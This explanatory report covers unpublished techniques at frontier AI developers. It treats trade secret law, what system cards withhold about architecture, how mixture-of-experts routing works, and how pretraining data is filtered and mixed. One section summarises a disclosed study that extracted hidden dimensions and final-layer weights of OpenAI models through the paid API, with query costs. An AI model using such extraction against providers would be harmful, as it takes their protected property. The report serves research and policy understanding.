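# Kinds of algorithmic secrets held by frontier AI developers

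## What counts as an algorithmic secret?

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or piece of design know-how that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems better or cheaper. The main holders are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their secrets range from ideas that fit in a sentence to software tens of thousands of lines long.

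Algorithms are one of three main inputs to AI, alongside data and computing power ("compute"), and better algorithms get more out of the other two. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a roughly threefold gain each year in effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms). The estimate does not separate published techniques from secret ones, so it does not measure what any one company keeps to itself.

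### Building and serving a model

A large language model predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each one into numbers. The model itself is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are learned during training. To predict the next token, a computer combines the input numbers with the weights through multiplication and addition. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition.

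The architecture is the plan of those calculations, including how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and how information passes between parts of the text. Most current language models are variants of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. An operation called attention lets the transformer draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. One variant, the mixture of experts, uses fewer FLOP by sending each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks.

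Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The weights start out random. The model predicts the next token in real text, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, or loss. This repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The developer must choose the hyperparameters, settings that the model does not learn, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and the batch size (how many tokens are used for each adjustment). GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, and was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million. By a common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Runs of that size are too expensive to repeat many times, so developers train small models first and fit scaling laws,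 formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is everything the developer does next to make it useful, capable and safe. The developer may train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model that has learned people's preferences. In an RL environment, they come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

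Inference is running the finished model for users. Every token of output uses compute and memory, so developers look for ways to store the weights with fewer digits, serve many requests at once, or train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs (distillation).

### RAND's definition and its edges

RAND uses the term "algorithmic insight", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as any new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes an AI system materially better, for example by improving its efficiency or performance or making it easier to deploy. They count both the idea and its implementation. They sort insights into three groups. Training-time insights include architectures, optimizers, scaling laws and methods of cleaning data. Post-training insights improve a model after pretraining, typically at low cost, and RLHF is the standard example. Inference and deployment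 insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use.

The groups overlap. RAND lists mixture of experts as both an architecture and an inference method, and lists distillation and chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its intermediate steps) twice each. The groups are best read as a rough guide to the stage at which a technique is used.

RAND's definition excludes compute, raw datasets, model weights, and knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight. It does include public knowledge that a company has packaged in a proprietary implementation. The definition does not require secrecy, and one of RAND's leading examples, the transformer, has been published. An algorithmic secret is therefore an insight in RAND's sense that its holder has not published.

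Two of the exclusions, weights and data, are not fully separate from algorithmic secrets. Weights are not a technique, but as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, access to them can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Data is harder to classify, as GPT-3 shows. Its largest source, a filtered copy of the public web archive Common Crawl, held 410 billion tokens, about 82% of everything collected, yet OpenAI drew only 60% of training examples from it. WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, made up about 4% of the collection and supplied 22% of the examples. During training the model saw the average WebText2 document nearly three times, and less than half of Common Crawl even once. The archive is a dataset and does not count, but the sampling percentages do because they are a decision about how to use it.

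Such percentages come from experiments. For Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, the researchers fixed Wikipedia at 2% of the training mix and computer code at 3%, then compared different splits of the remaining 95%. They settled on half filtered web pages, 30% books, and 10% each of news and a second web collection because that split did well across all their test tasks (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). This kind of experiment, which changes or removes one component to measure its contribution, is called an ablation. A cleaned dataset is still hard to classify, because whoever holds it has the result of the filtering but not the method that produced it.

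### From publishing to withholding

OpenAI and DeepMind used to publish these details. *Exploring ChatGPT and its Impact on Society* (2024) gives the disclosed sizes of OpenAI's first two GPT models, 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The GPT-3 paper disclosed much more, including the data mixture and the layers, batch sizes and learning rates for eight models of different sizes. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the optimizers, the number of training steps (250,000), the batch size and the number of documents in the dataset (20.3 million).

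OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) described GPT-4 as a transformer-style model pretrained on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then fine-tuned with RLHF. The report withheld "further details" about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" without saying which mattered more.

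The GPT-4 Technical Report discloses only part of how OpenAI predicted the model's final loss. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, taken from earlier published work, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The report omits the fitted values of a, b and c, and its chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's. Readers can therefore see that the prediction was accurate, but they can't work out how much compute OpenAI used. The report also doesn't describe the "infrastructure and optimization methods" that made small runs such good predictors of a large one, and those methods are presumably the valuable part.

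*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), published the same month as the report, criticized it for omitting almost everything needed to understand the architecture. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the practice of withholding such details has since spread because of commercial interest. However, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Untangling AI Openness* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in January 2025 that the company may have been "on the wrong side of history" over openness, and that OpenAI later released an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. More broadly, they argue that data, code, weights, operating records and staff knowledge can each be more or less open, so a company can release a model's weights while keeping its training recipe secret.

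### The legal test, and why not patents

A company that withholds a technique usually relies on trade secret law. The American federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers nearly any kind of technical or business information, however its owner stores it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, divides the test into three conditions:

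- The information is not generally known to others who could profit from it, and they could not readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

A novel combination of public information can count as a secret. This matters for AI developers because a training recipe may consist largely of published techniques combined in an unpublished way. Facts that an employee has memorised can also count, but the employee's own skills and talents cannot.

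The legal category is wider than the one RAND defines. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) lists training datasets and model weights among the possible trade secrets, and Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* treats frontier weights as an easy case. But the protection is limited, because the statute expressly leaves reverse engineering and independent derivation lawful. Developers try to restrict reverse engineering by contract. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, summarising work by the law professor Camilla Hrdy, describes terms of use that restrict customers' attempts to reverse engineer the models.

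A patent would bind even an independent inventor for twenty years, according to *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, but developers still mostly prefer secrecy. Hrdy, on the blog Written Description (2025), attributes this mainly to how easy the secrets are to keep. She adds that the patent office may publish an application within 18 months, that courts may find the subject matter ineligible, and that infringement is hard to detect, because if outsiders cannot readily discover a method, its owner will struggle to discover that a rival is using it. Wright, a student author for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, cites *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, where applying machine learning to a familiar process was not enough for eligibility. The claim must improve how the AI itself works. Many of frontier developers' techniques would do that, so eligibility is probably the weaker objection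 for them. Speed is a stronger one, since the patent process often outlasts the technology's commercial life, as Wright also observes.

### How outsiders know anything

Court records are the most specific public evidence. Courts want a description of the actual secret, so a plaintiff who cites only "machine learning" or "proprietary software" is unlikely to succeed, according to Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI* (2024). But a complaint is one side's allegation, and the parties commonly ask the court to seal the technical detail. The public record may therefore show that a dispute concerned training code, for example, but reveal little about what the code did.

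Leaks can include details that court files lack, but their quality varies widely. Other engineers can examine a leaked document or piece of code, while an anonymous account of a model's size is hearsay until a second source or a later publication confirms it.

A gap in a technical report is reliable evidence that the developer withheld information, but not that the information, or the method behind it, is special. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in the research centre's transparency index, gives GPT-4 a score of zero for disclosing data size, though OpenAI could have passed the test by reporting the size to one significant figure. A company may also stay silent about an ordinary recipe, perhaps to avoid lawsuits over the text it used.

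Companies' own statements are good evidence that a type of technique exists, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because companies are promoting their products. The statements can also be misread. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, and said this excluded earlier research and ablations. Outside analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Neither figure is the cost of finding the training recipe.

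Outsiders can study a developer's products without relying on its disclosures, by timing a model's responses, comparing prices and running benchmarks. These measurements can reveal some features of an architecture, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. Inference from scaling laws alone is also unreliable. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models* (2023) calculated that a model of the size under discussion would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, roughly 60 times what had been available for GPT-3. Such a result could mean that the guess about size was wrong, that the dataset was much larger, or that the model departed from the published laws. Measurement works better for estimating the combined effect of secrets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates from outside that compute drives most progress at the frontier and that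 techniques specific to one developer contribute only modestly, while the efficiency gains that make less advanced models cheaper have a meaningful proprietary part. Such estimates help show how much secrets are worth in aggregate but can't be used to identify individual ones.

### Seven kinds of secret

Know-how can be an idea that one person can explain to another, a document, working code, or a skill that engineers acquire by practice. Most secrets exist in several of these forms at once. The form affects how a secret leaks and whether the law protects it, since skill belongs to the employee. The examples below illustrate each kind, and some developers have published their own versions.

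| Kind of secret | Example | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How a mixture-of-experts model decides which sub-networks handle each token | Idea, code |
| Pretraining data | The share of training examples drawn from each source, and the filters that clean them | Document, code |
| Scaling and hyperparameters | The fitted constants of a scaling law, and rules for setting the learning rate as models grow | Document, skill |
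| Post-training and RL | A set of RL environments with their scoring programs, and the order in which to use them | Code, document, skill |
| Infrastructure | Software that spreads one training run over thousands of chips and recovers when some fail | Code, skill |
| Inference | A scheduling method that serves many users' requests on the same chips | Code, idea |
| Failed experiments and internal tests | A record of changes that helped small models and did nothing for large ones | Document, skill |

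## What do developers hide about model architecture?

Closed developers, which sell access to a model without releasing its weights, usually keep its architecture private too. The choices that they leave out of their public documents include:

- how many parameters the model has in total, and how many it uses for each token (the active parameters), which largely set the cost of running it
- the number and size of the experts, if the model is a mixture of experts
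- the attention variant, which determines which earlier tokens the model consults for each new one and how much it stores about them
- the method for handling long inputs, since developers often pretrain on short passages and extend the limit later
- how a setting such as "high reasoning effort" changes the computation
- whether one product name covers several models, and what decides which of them answers

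### What the 2026 system cards contain

Developers publish a system card or model card with each major release, mostly to report safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short, general section on data and training, which says that the data are diverse and filtered and that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason at length before it answers. The section gives no parameter count or expert count and does not describe attention. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate form for European regulators, puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, the top band on the form, and states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. The form has no question about architecture.

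Google has disclosed slightly more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* card describes a sparse mixture of experts and credits architectural changes with part of the improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro, but doesn't give sizes. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google promises more information than in earlier cards, but the areas it hopes will help developers are training data, distribution and intended uses. The architecture entry in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card only refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google does give customers the limits they need, up to one million tokens of input and 64,000 of output.

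Google's open models show that it withholds the Gemini figures by choice. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* page lists Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B at 25.2 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active.

Anthropic discloses more about how its products relate to each other than about how they work. Its *Claude Fable 5* card states that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same weights, and that Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Where those safeguards trigger, Fable 5 scores about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which would fit a system that passes such requests to the older model. Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. The Claude Opus 4.6 card has a heading for "extended and adaptive thinking modes", so Anthropic does disclose that several reasoning settings exist.

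OpenAI likewise disclosed in 2025 that its GPT-5 product used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, but it did not disclose the size of either. None of the three companies has published a parameter count for its current flagship model.

Developers can let outsiders check a design without publishing it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many technical details are legitimately confidential and propose that independent auditors examine model internals and training processes under nondisclosure agreements.

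### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a transformer combines attention with a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. In a mixture of experts, designers replace that network with many smaller ones and train a router to pick a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full procedure for one such model:

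1. The token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, called a vector.
2. The router compares this vector with a learned vector for each of 256 experts, and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
3. The router keeps the eight experts with the highest scores. It divides each score by the sum of the eight, which produces weights that add up to 1.
4. The eight experts process the token. The layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results together, along with the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

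The output is h = u + S(u) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(u), where u is the token's vector, S is the shared expert, Eᵢ is one of the 256 routed experts and gᵢ is that expert's weight. The weight is zero for the 248 experts that the router did not pick.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router learns during training how to divide the work among the experts, and it selects experts again for every token at every layer that has them. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so the word "expert" can mislead. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, loosely describes a mixture of experts as a set of specialised models, such as one for maths and one for coding.

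Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle while other chips are overloaded. Earlier designers added a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

DeepSeek's engineers mainly used a different correction, giving each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score only when it picks the top eight. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. For example, an overloaded expert with a score of 0.62 and a bias of −0.05 would lose its place to an expert with a score of 0.60 and no bias. The weights in step 3 still come from the original scores, so the correction changes which experts run but not how much each one counts.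 DeepSeek also kept a very small version of the old penalty and stopped adjusting the biases for the last 500 billion tokens of training. Developers usually find settings like these through experiments, and closed developers do not publish this kind of detail.

Designers also decide how finely to divide the network into experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek splits each expert into several smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them. The computation per token stays about the same, but the router can choose from many more combinations. For example, there are 120 ways to choose 2 experts out of 16, but if each expert is split into four, there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 out of 64.

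### What DeepSeek-V3 saves

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The published dimensions show that the difference comes almost entirely from experts the token doesn't use. Each expert consists of three grids of weights, each 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million in total. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 have experts, with 257 in each, including the shared one. The experts therefore hold about 656 billion weights (58 × 257 × 44 million). A token uses nine experts in each of the 58 layers, or about 23 billion weights.

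| Part of the model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 656 billion | 23 billion |
| Everything else, mainly attention | 15 billion | 14 billion |
| Total | 671 billion | 37 billion |

Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same text, or 18 times as much. The factor of 18 overstates the saving, because a dense model of that size would probably perform better. A fairer comparison is with a smaller dense model that performs equally well. A mixture of experts also saves no memory, since the chips must still hold all 671 billion weights.

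The proportion of active parameters varies widely between models. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives 46.7 billion total and 13 billion active parameters for Mixtral, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in late 2023. Mixtral therefore uses 28% of its weights for each token, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Google describes Gemini as a sparse mixture of experts but gives neither number, so outsiders learn little about what it costs to run.

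### The 2023 account of GPT-4

The best-known claim about a closed architecture concerns GPT-4. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said in an interview that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. In July the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published a longer account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and used two experts for each token. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 13 trillion tokens with 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

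The figures are consistent with each other. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters total 1.78 trillion parameters. Running two of them over 13 trillion tokens, at six FLOP per parameter, takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP before counting attention, which is reasonably close to the claimed total FLOP. This shows only that the account is coherent, since someone who understood the subject could have invented matching numbers. Hotz and SemiAnalysis agreed on the model's total size but disagreed on the number of experts, and they may have relied on some of the same people.

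OpenAI has not confirmed the account. The closest thing to outside support came in March 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Huang could have known this because Nvidia supplied OpenAI's chips, but he may have been repeating the published figure. The total is therefore plausible, though claims about the number and size of the experts still come from anonymous sources.

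### Measuring a model from outside

Outsiders can infer only part of a model's architecture from response times and benchmark results. However, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the exact hidden dimension of five OpenAI models using only the programming interface (API) available to paying customers. The hidden dimension, or width, is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. OpenAI confirmed all five results.

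The widths of the models ada, babbage and babbage-002 were 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536, and each cost one or two dollars in queries to find. Finding the widths of the two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the whole final layer of weights, apart from an unavoidable mathematical ambiguity, for less than $20 in total. They estimated that doing the same for the gpt-3.5-turbo models would cost $2,000 to $8,000, and did not attempt it.

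OpenAI had approved the experiments in advance. It asked the researchers not to publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they agreed. They also deleted the data, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive to use. But Finlayson and colleagues, who had found the same weakness independently, estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

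Width is less informative about a modern model than about an older dense one. Carlini and colleagues note that width often correlates with total size, but DeepSeek-V3 is narrower than Meta's LLaMA 65B (7,168 versus 8,192) and has ten times as many parameters. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer. They also showed how providers can disguise the width, making a model 768 wide look 1,024 wide. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines what can be learned from the outputs about the layer beneath.

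### Architecture ideas published since 2025

Several Chinese companies kept publishing their model designs after closed developers stopped. Much of the recent work concerns attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Sparse attention reduces the computation by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones.

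In *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers trained a model to make that selection from the start of pretraining. On texts of 64,000 tokens, attention ran up to nine times faster when the model read and up to six times faster in the backward calculations that training requires. Quality matched or exceeded that of ordinary attention on their benchmarks. DeepSeek put a related method into its V3.2-Exp model that September and cut its API prices by more than half. The price cut suggests that the method worked in a real service, though it is weaker evidence than a benchmark because a company may cut prices for other reasons.

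Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported in *Kimi Linear* (2025) that a model combining two attention methods generated text up to about six times faster on inputs of a million tokens, partly because it stores less about earlier tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines a hybrid of this kind with a very sparse mixture of experts, with only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters active. Alibaba reported that the model performed as well as or better than its own dense 32-billion-parameter model and took less than a tenth of the compute to train.

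Another change concerns residual connections, the paths that carry a token's vector past each layer so that the layer only adds to it. Earlier researchers had replaced the single path with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that this became unstable in larger models because the mixing could amplify signals from layer to layer. *mHC: Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2025) proposes restricting the mixing so that the total signal stays the same size. DeepSeek reported that in a model with 27 billion parameters, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from about 44% to 51% and training time increased by 6.7%.

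Google has experimented with how its open models produce text. According to Nvidia, DiffusionGemma generates 256 tokens in parallel instead of one at a time, and produces more than 1,100 tokens per second on one type of Nvidia chip when serving few requests at once.

The companies measured all these gains themselves, mostly against their own baselines. Other developers can at least test the methods, which they cannot do with an unexplained improvement in a closed model.

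### How much secret value remains

One view is that closed developers have little left to hide because public architectures have converged on a few ideas. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* argues that DeepSeek-V3's architecture was not an unexpected breakthrough. Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and DeepSeek had described its own version in January 2024, almost a year before V3. According to *Assembly of Experts*, DeepSeek had built six models on the V3 architecture by mid-2025. One was R1, a reasoning model that improved on V3 through post-training. If a company can make that much progress without changing the architecture, lack of access to a rival's unpublished architecture is probably not the main thing holding other developers back.

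The opposing view is that closed developers should know at least as much about architecture as the public does, because Google can combine anything DeepSeek publishes with its own unpublished work, while DeepSeek cannot use Google's unpublished work. Closed developers also have more compute for testing ideas. Google's statement that architecture contributed to Gemini 2.5's gains weakly supports this view. But Google gave no ablation in the model card, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from architecture and how much from data or compute. OpenAI credits its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment on the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, and does not single out architecture.

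A long input limit is weaker evidence of an unpublished method than it used to be. When Google offered a million-token limit with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, few published methods could explain it at that quality. Kimi Linear and similar designs now offer possible explanations, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit does not by itself imply an unpublished method.

Evidence for convergence is fairly strong for broad ideas but much weaker for details. DeepSeek's residual connections failed in larger models until its researchers found the right restriction, and a closed developer may have dozens of such unpublished fixes. Most would make a model cheaper to train or run. This fits the outside estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that proprietary techniques contribute modestly at the frontier and more to efficiency.

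Secrets about architecture also seem to last only a short time before others discover them or something better replaces them. If the SemiAnalysis account is right, GPT-4's use of a mixture of experts stayed private for less than a year after OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022. Mistral released Mixtral, also a mixture-of-experts model, five months after the account appeared. Google had already published the method, so Mistral did not need the leak to learn it, but the reports may have made other developers more confident that it worked at GPT-4's scale.

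## What do developers hide about pretraining data?

Meta changed little about its architecture between Llama 2 and Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the newer models' gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger training runs. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), developers often treat their data preparation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets".

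Preparing pretraining data takes about seven steps, each with a decision that developers usually withhold:

| Step | What developers withhold |
|---|---|
| Collection | Which websites, archives and licensed collections they use |
| Text extraction | What their software keeps from each web page |
| Deduplication | How similar two pages must be to count as copies, and which pages they compare |
| Quality filtering | The examples of good text that train the filter, and the cut-off score |
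| Mixing | The share of training tokens that comes from each source |
| Ordering | When the mixture changes during training, and to what |
| Synthetic rewriting | The prompt, the model that rewrites the text, and the text it starts from |

### Collecting and cleaning web pages

Many developers start with Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied most of GPT-3's data. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. Developers license text and buy material, such as RL tasks, for later training stages.

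Web pages contain menus, advertisements and code as well as text, so developers need software to extract the useful part. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on text from two free extraction tools and on the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. On an average of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the models trained on the tools' text scored 24.1 and 24.5, and the model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7.

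Next, developers remove copies, since some web documents appear millions of times, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model. Penedo and colleagues found that removing too many copies can make models worse. They worked with 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the oldest from 2013, and tested each decision by training 1.71-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data. They trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

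Hugging Face researchers building the FineWeb dataset first removed near-copies across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. This cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but barely improved the models. They then examined a 2013 snapshot, where only about a tenth of the text had survived. A model trained on the discarded text did better than one trained on the surviving text, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years, so comparing old snapshots with newer ones removes those pages from the old snapshots and leaves mostly junk. Removing copies within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

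### What a good filter is worth

Early filters used simple rules, such as deleting pages where few lines end in punctuation. Many developers now train a small model, called a classifier, to score every page, and keep only pages that score above a cut-off. Some also filter out dangerous knowledge, such as details of biological weapons.

Li, Fang and colleagues used 240 trillion tokens of web text and ran 416 baseline experiments with fixed training settings, so that differences in results came from the data. Changing details of the filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 35% to 44%. The best classifier used fastText, a simple free tool, and did better than asking a language model to judge each page.

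The choice of examples of good text used to train the classifier made a large difference. The final model scored 35.7 on the 22-test average when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were chatbot-style questions and answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Loosening the cut-off from the top 10% of pages to the top 20% lowered the 41.0 score to 38.7. An employee could tell a rival the best examples and cut-off in one sentence.

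Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. Keeping only pages that the classifier scored at least 3 reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the smaller set scored 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a test of school science.

Outsiders can do this research without frontier budgets. Datasets that did well with a 2.8-billion-parameter model also did well with a 7-billion-parameter one (the correlation was 0.98). Li, Fang and colleagues used their best filter to train a 7-billion-parameter model with about one-sixth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Their model scored 64% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Llama, and was weaker at code and mathematics.

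### How mixture weights turn into repeated passes

After filtering, the developer gives each source a weight, its share of the training tokens. A small source with a large weight has to repeat. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give the formula:

passes = weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

For example, a developer might train a model on 10 trillion tokens from three sources:

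| Source | Size (tokens) | Weight | Tokens drawn | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 20 trillion | 70% | 7 trillion | 0.35 |
| Code | 1 trillion | 20% | 2 trillion | 2 |
| Mathematics | 0.1 trillion | 10% | 1 trillion | 10 |

The model trains once on about a third of the web pages and ten times on all of the mathematics. On early passes it learns patterns that help with new text, but later it increasingly memorises exact wording, including errors, which is called overfitting.

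Sedova and colleagues estimate that r passes over a source are worth 1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)) passes over fresh text, where r₁ is a constant fitted to experiments. If r₁ were 5, the ten passes over mathematics would be worth about 5.2, and no number of passes would be worth more than 6. This formula describes diminishing returns, but repetition can also make a model worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that each additional pass does more damage than the last.

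Researchers disagree about how many times a model can safely train on the same data. Earlier experiments that repeated an entire dataset suggested a limit of about four passes. In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues found that a scarce source could be repeated 15 to 20 times if the rest of the mixture was fresh. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that about five passes worked best for mathematics, and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. Some of Sedova's scarce sources made up a much smaller fraction of the training run, which may explain part of the difference.

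Sedova and colleagues also found that larger models overfit sooner. Li, Gu and colleagues found the same when they held the amount of training data fixed, but larger models tolerated slightly more repetition when the data grew in proportion to the model. Developers usually increase model size and data together, so the last result is more relevant to them.

These limits also affect how developers test a mixture. In the example above, a trial run with one-sixteenth of the tokens would not get through all the mathematics even once, so a 10% weight would look harmless. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Repetition Mismatch* by shrinking the data sources by the same factor as the run. They mixed Wikipedia articles with web text for a 1.17-billion-parameter model. An ordinary small trial missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, and the corrected trial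 missed it by 10.

### Finding the best mixture

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data, described how it searched for mixtures while developing its Olmo 3 models. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, set out three steps:

1. Train many small models, each on a different mixture. The number needed is about three times the number of sources, so 64 sources need about 195 models. Models with 30 million parameters are large enough, but models with 1 million ranked the mixtures unreliably.
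2. Fit a formula that predicts test performance from the weights.
3. Find the weights with the best predicted performance, while limiting how often each source repeats.

In a test with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, tuned mixtures of data sources did about 12% better on a set of tasks than the natural mix, which weights each source by its size. The best one matched the natural mix's final performance in a third of the training steps. Frontier developers already tune their mixtures, so a secret mixture's advantage over a good public one is probably much smaller.

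Methods differ in how much repetition they allow. *LinMix* (2026) describes one earlier method that caps weights using a fixed factor of 15 and another that sets the cap so that no data repeats. If the factor applies to a source's natural share, the first method would limit mathematics in the example to about 7% of the mixture, and the second would limit it to 1%.

Formulas can now predict fairly well how a data mixture will affect a model's loss. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters for mixtures not used to fit the formula, with an average error of 0.15%. A developer still has to fit such a formula to its own data, and the fitted values would be worth hiding.

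### Ordering and rewriting

A developer can keep one mixture throughout training or change it along the way. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, calls these static and dynamic mixing. A common change, called annealing, is to finish with a higher share of the best text while lowering the learning rate. Meta tested annealing on practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks. It raised the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% and 6.4% but hardly improved those of a 405-billion-parameter model. A technique that helps a small model may therefore be of little use for a frontier model.

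Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages, for example as textbook passages or questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) argues that good text has become scarce now that models train on trillions of tokens. It reports that Moonshot AI, Alibaba and xAI have made large collections of rewritten text, and that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data in its work on GPT-5. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in presenting the method as important.

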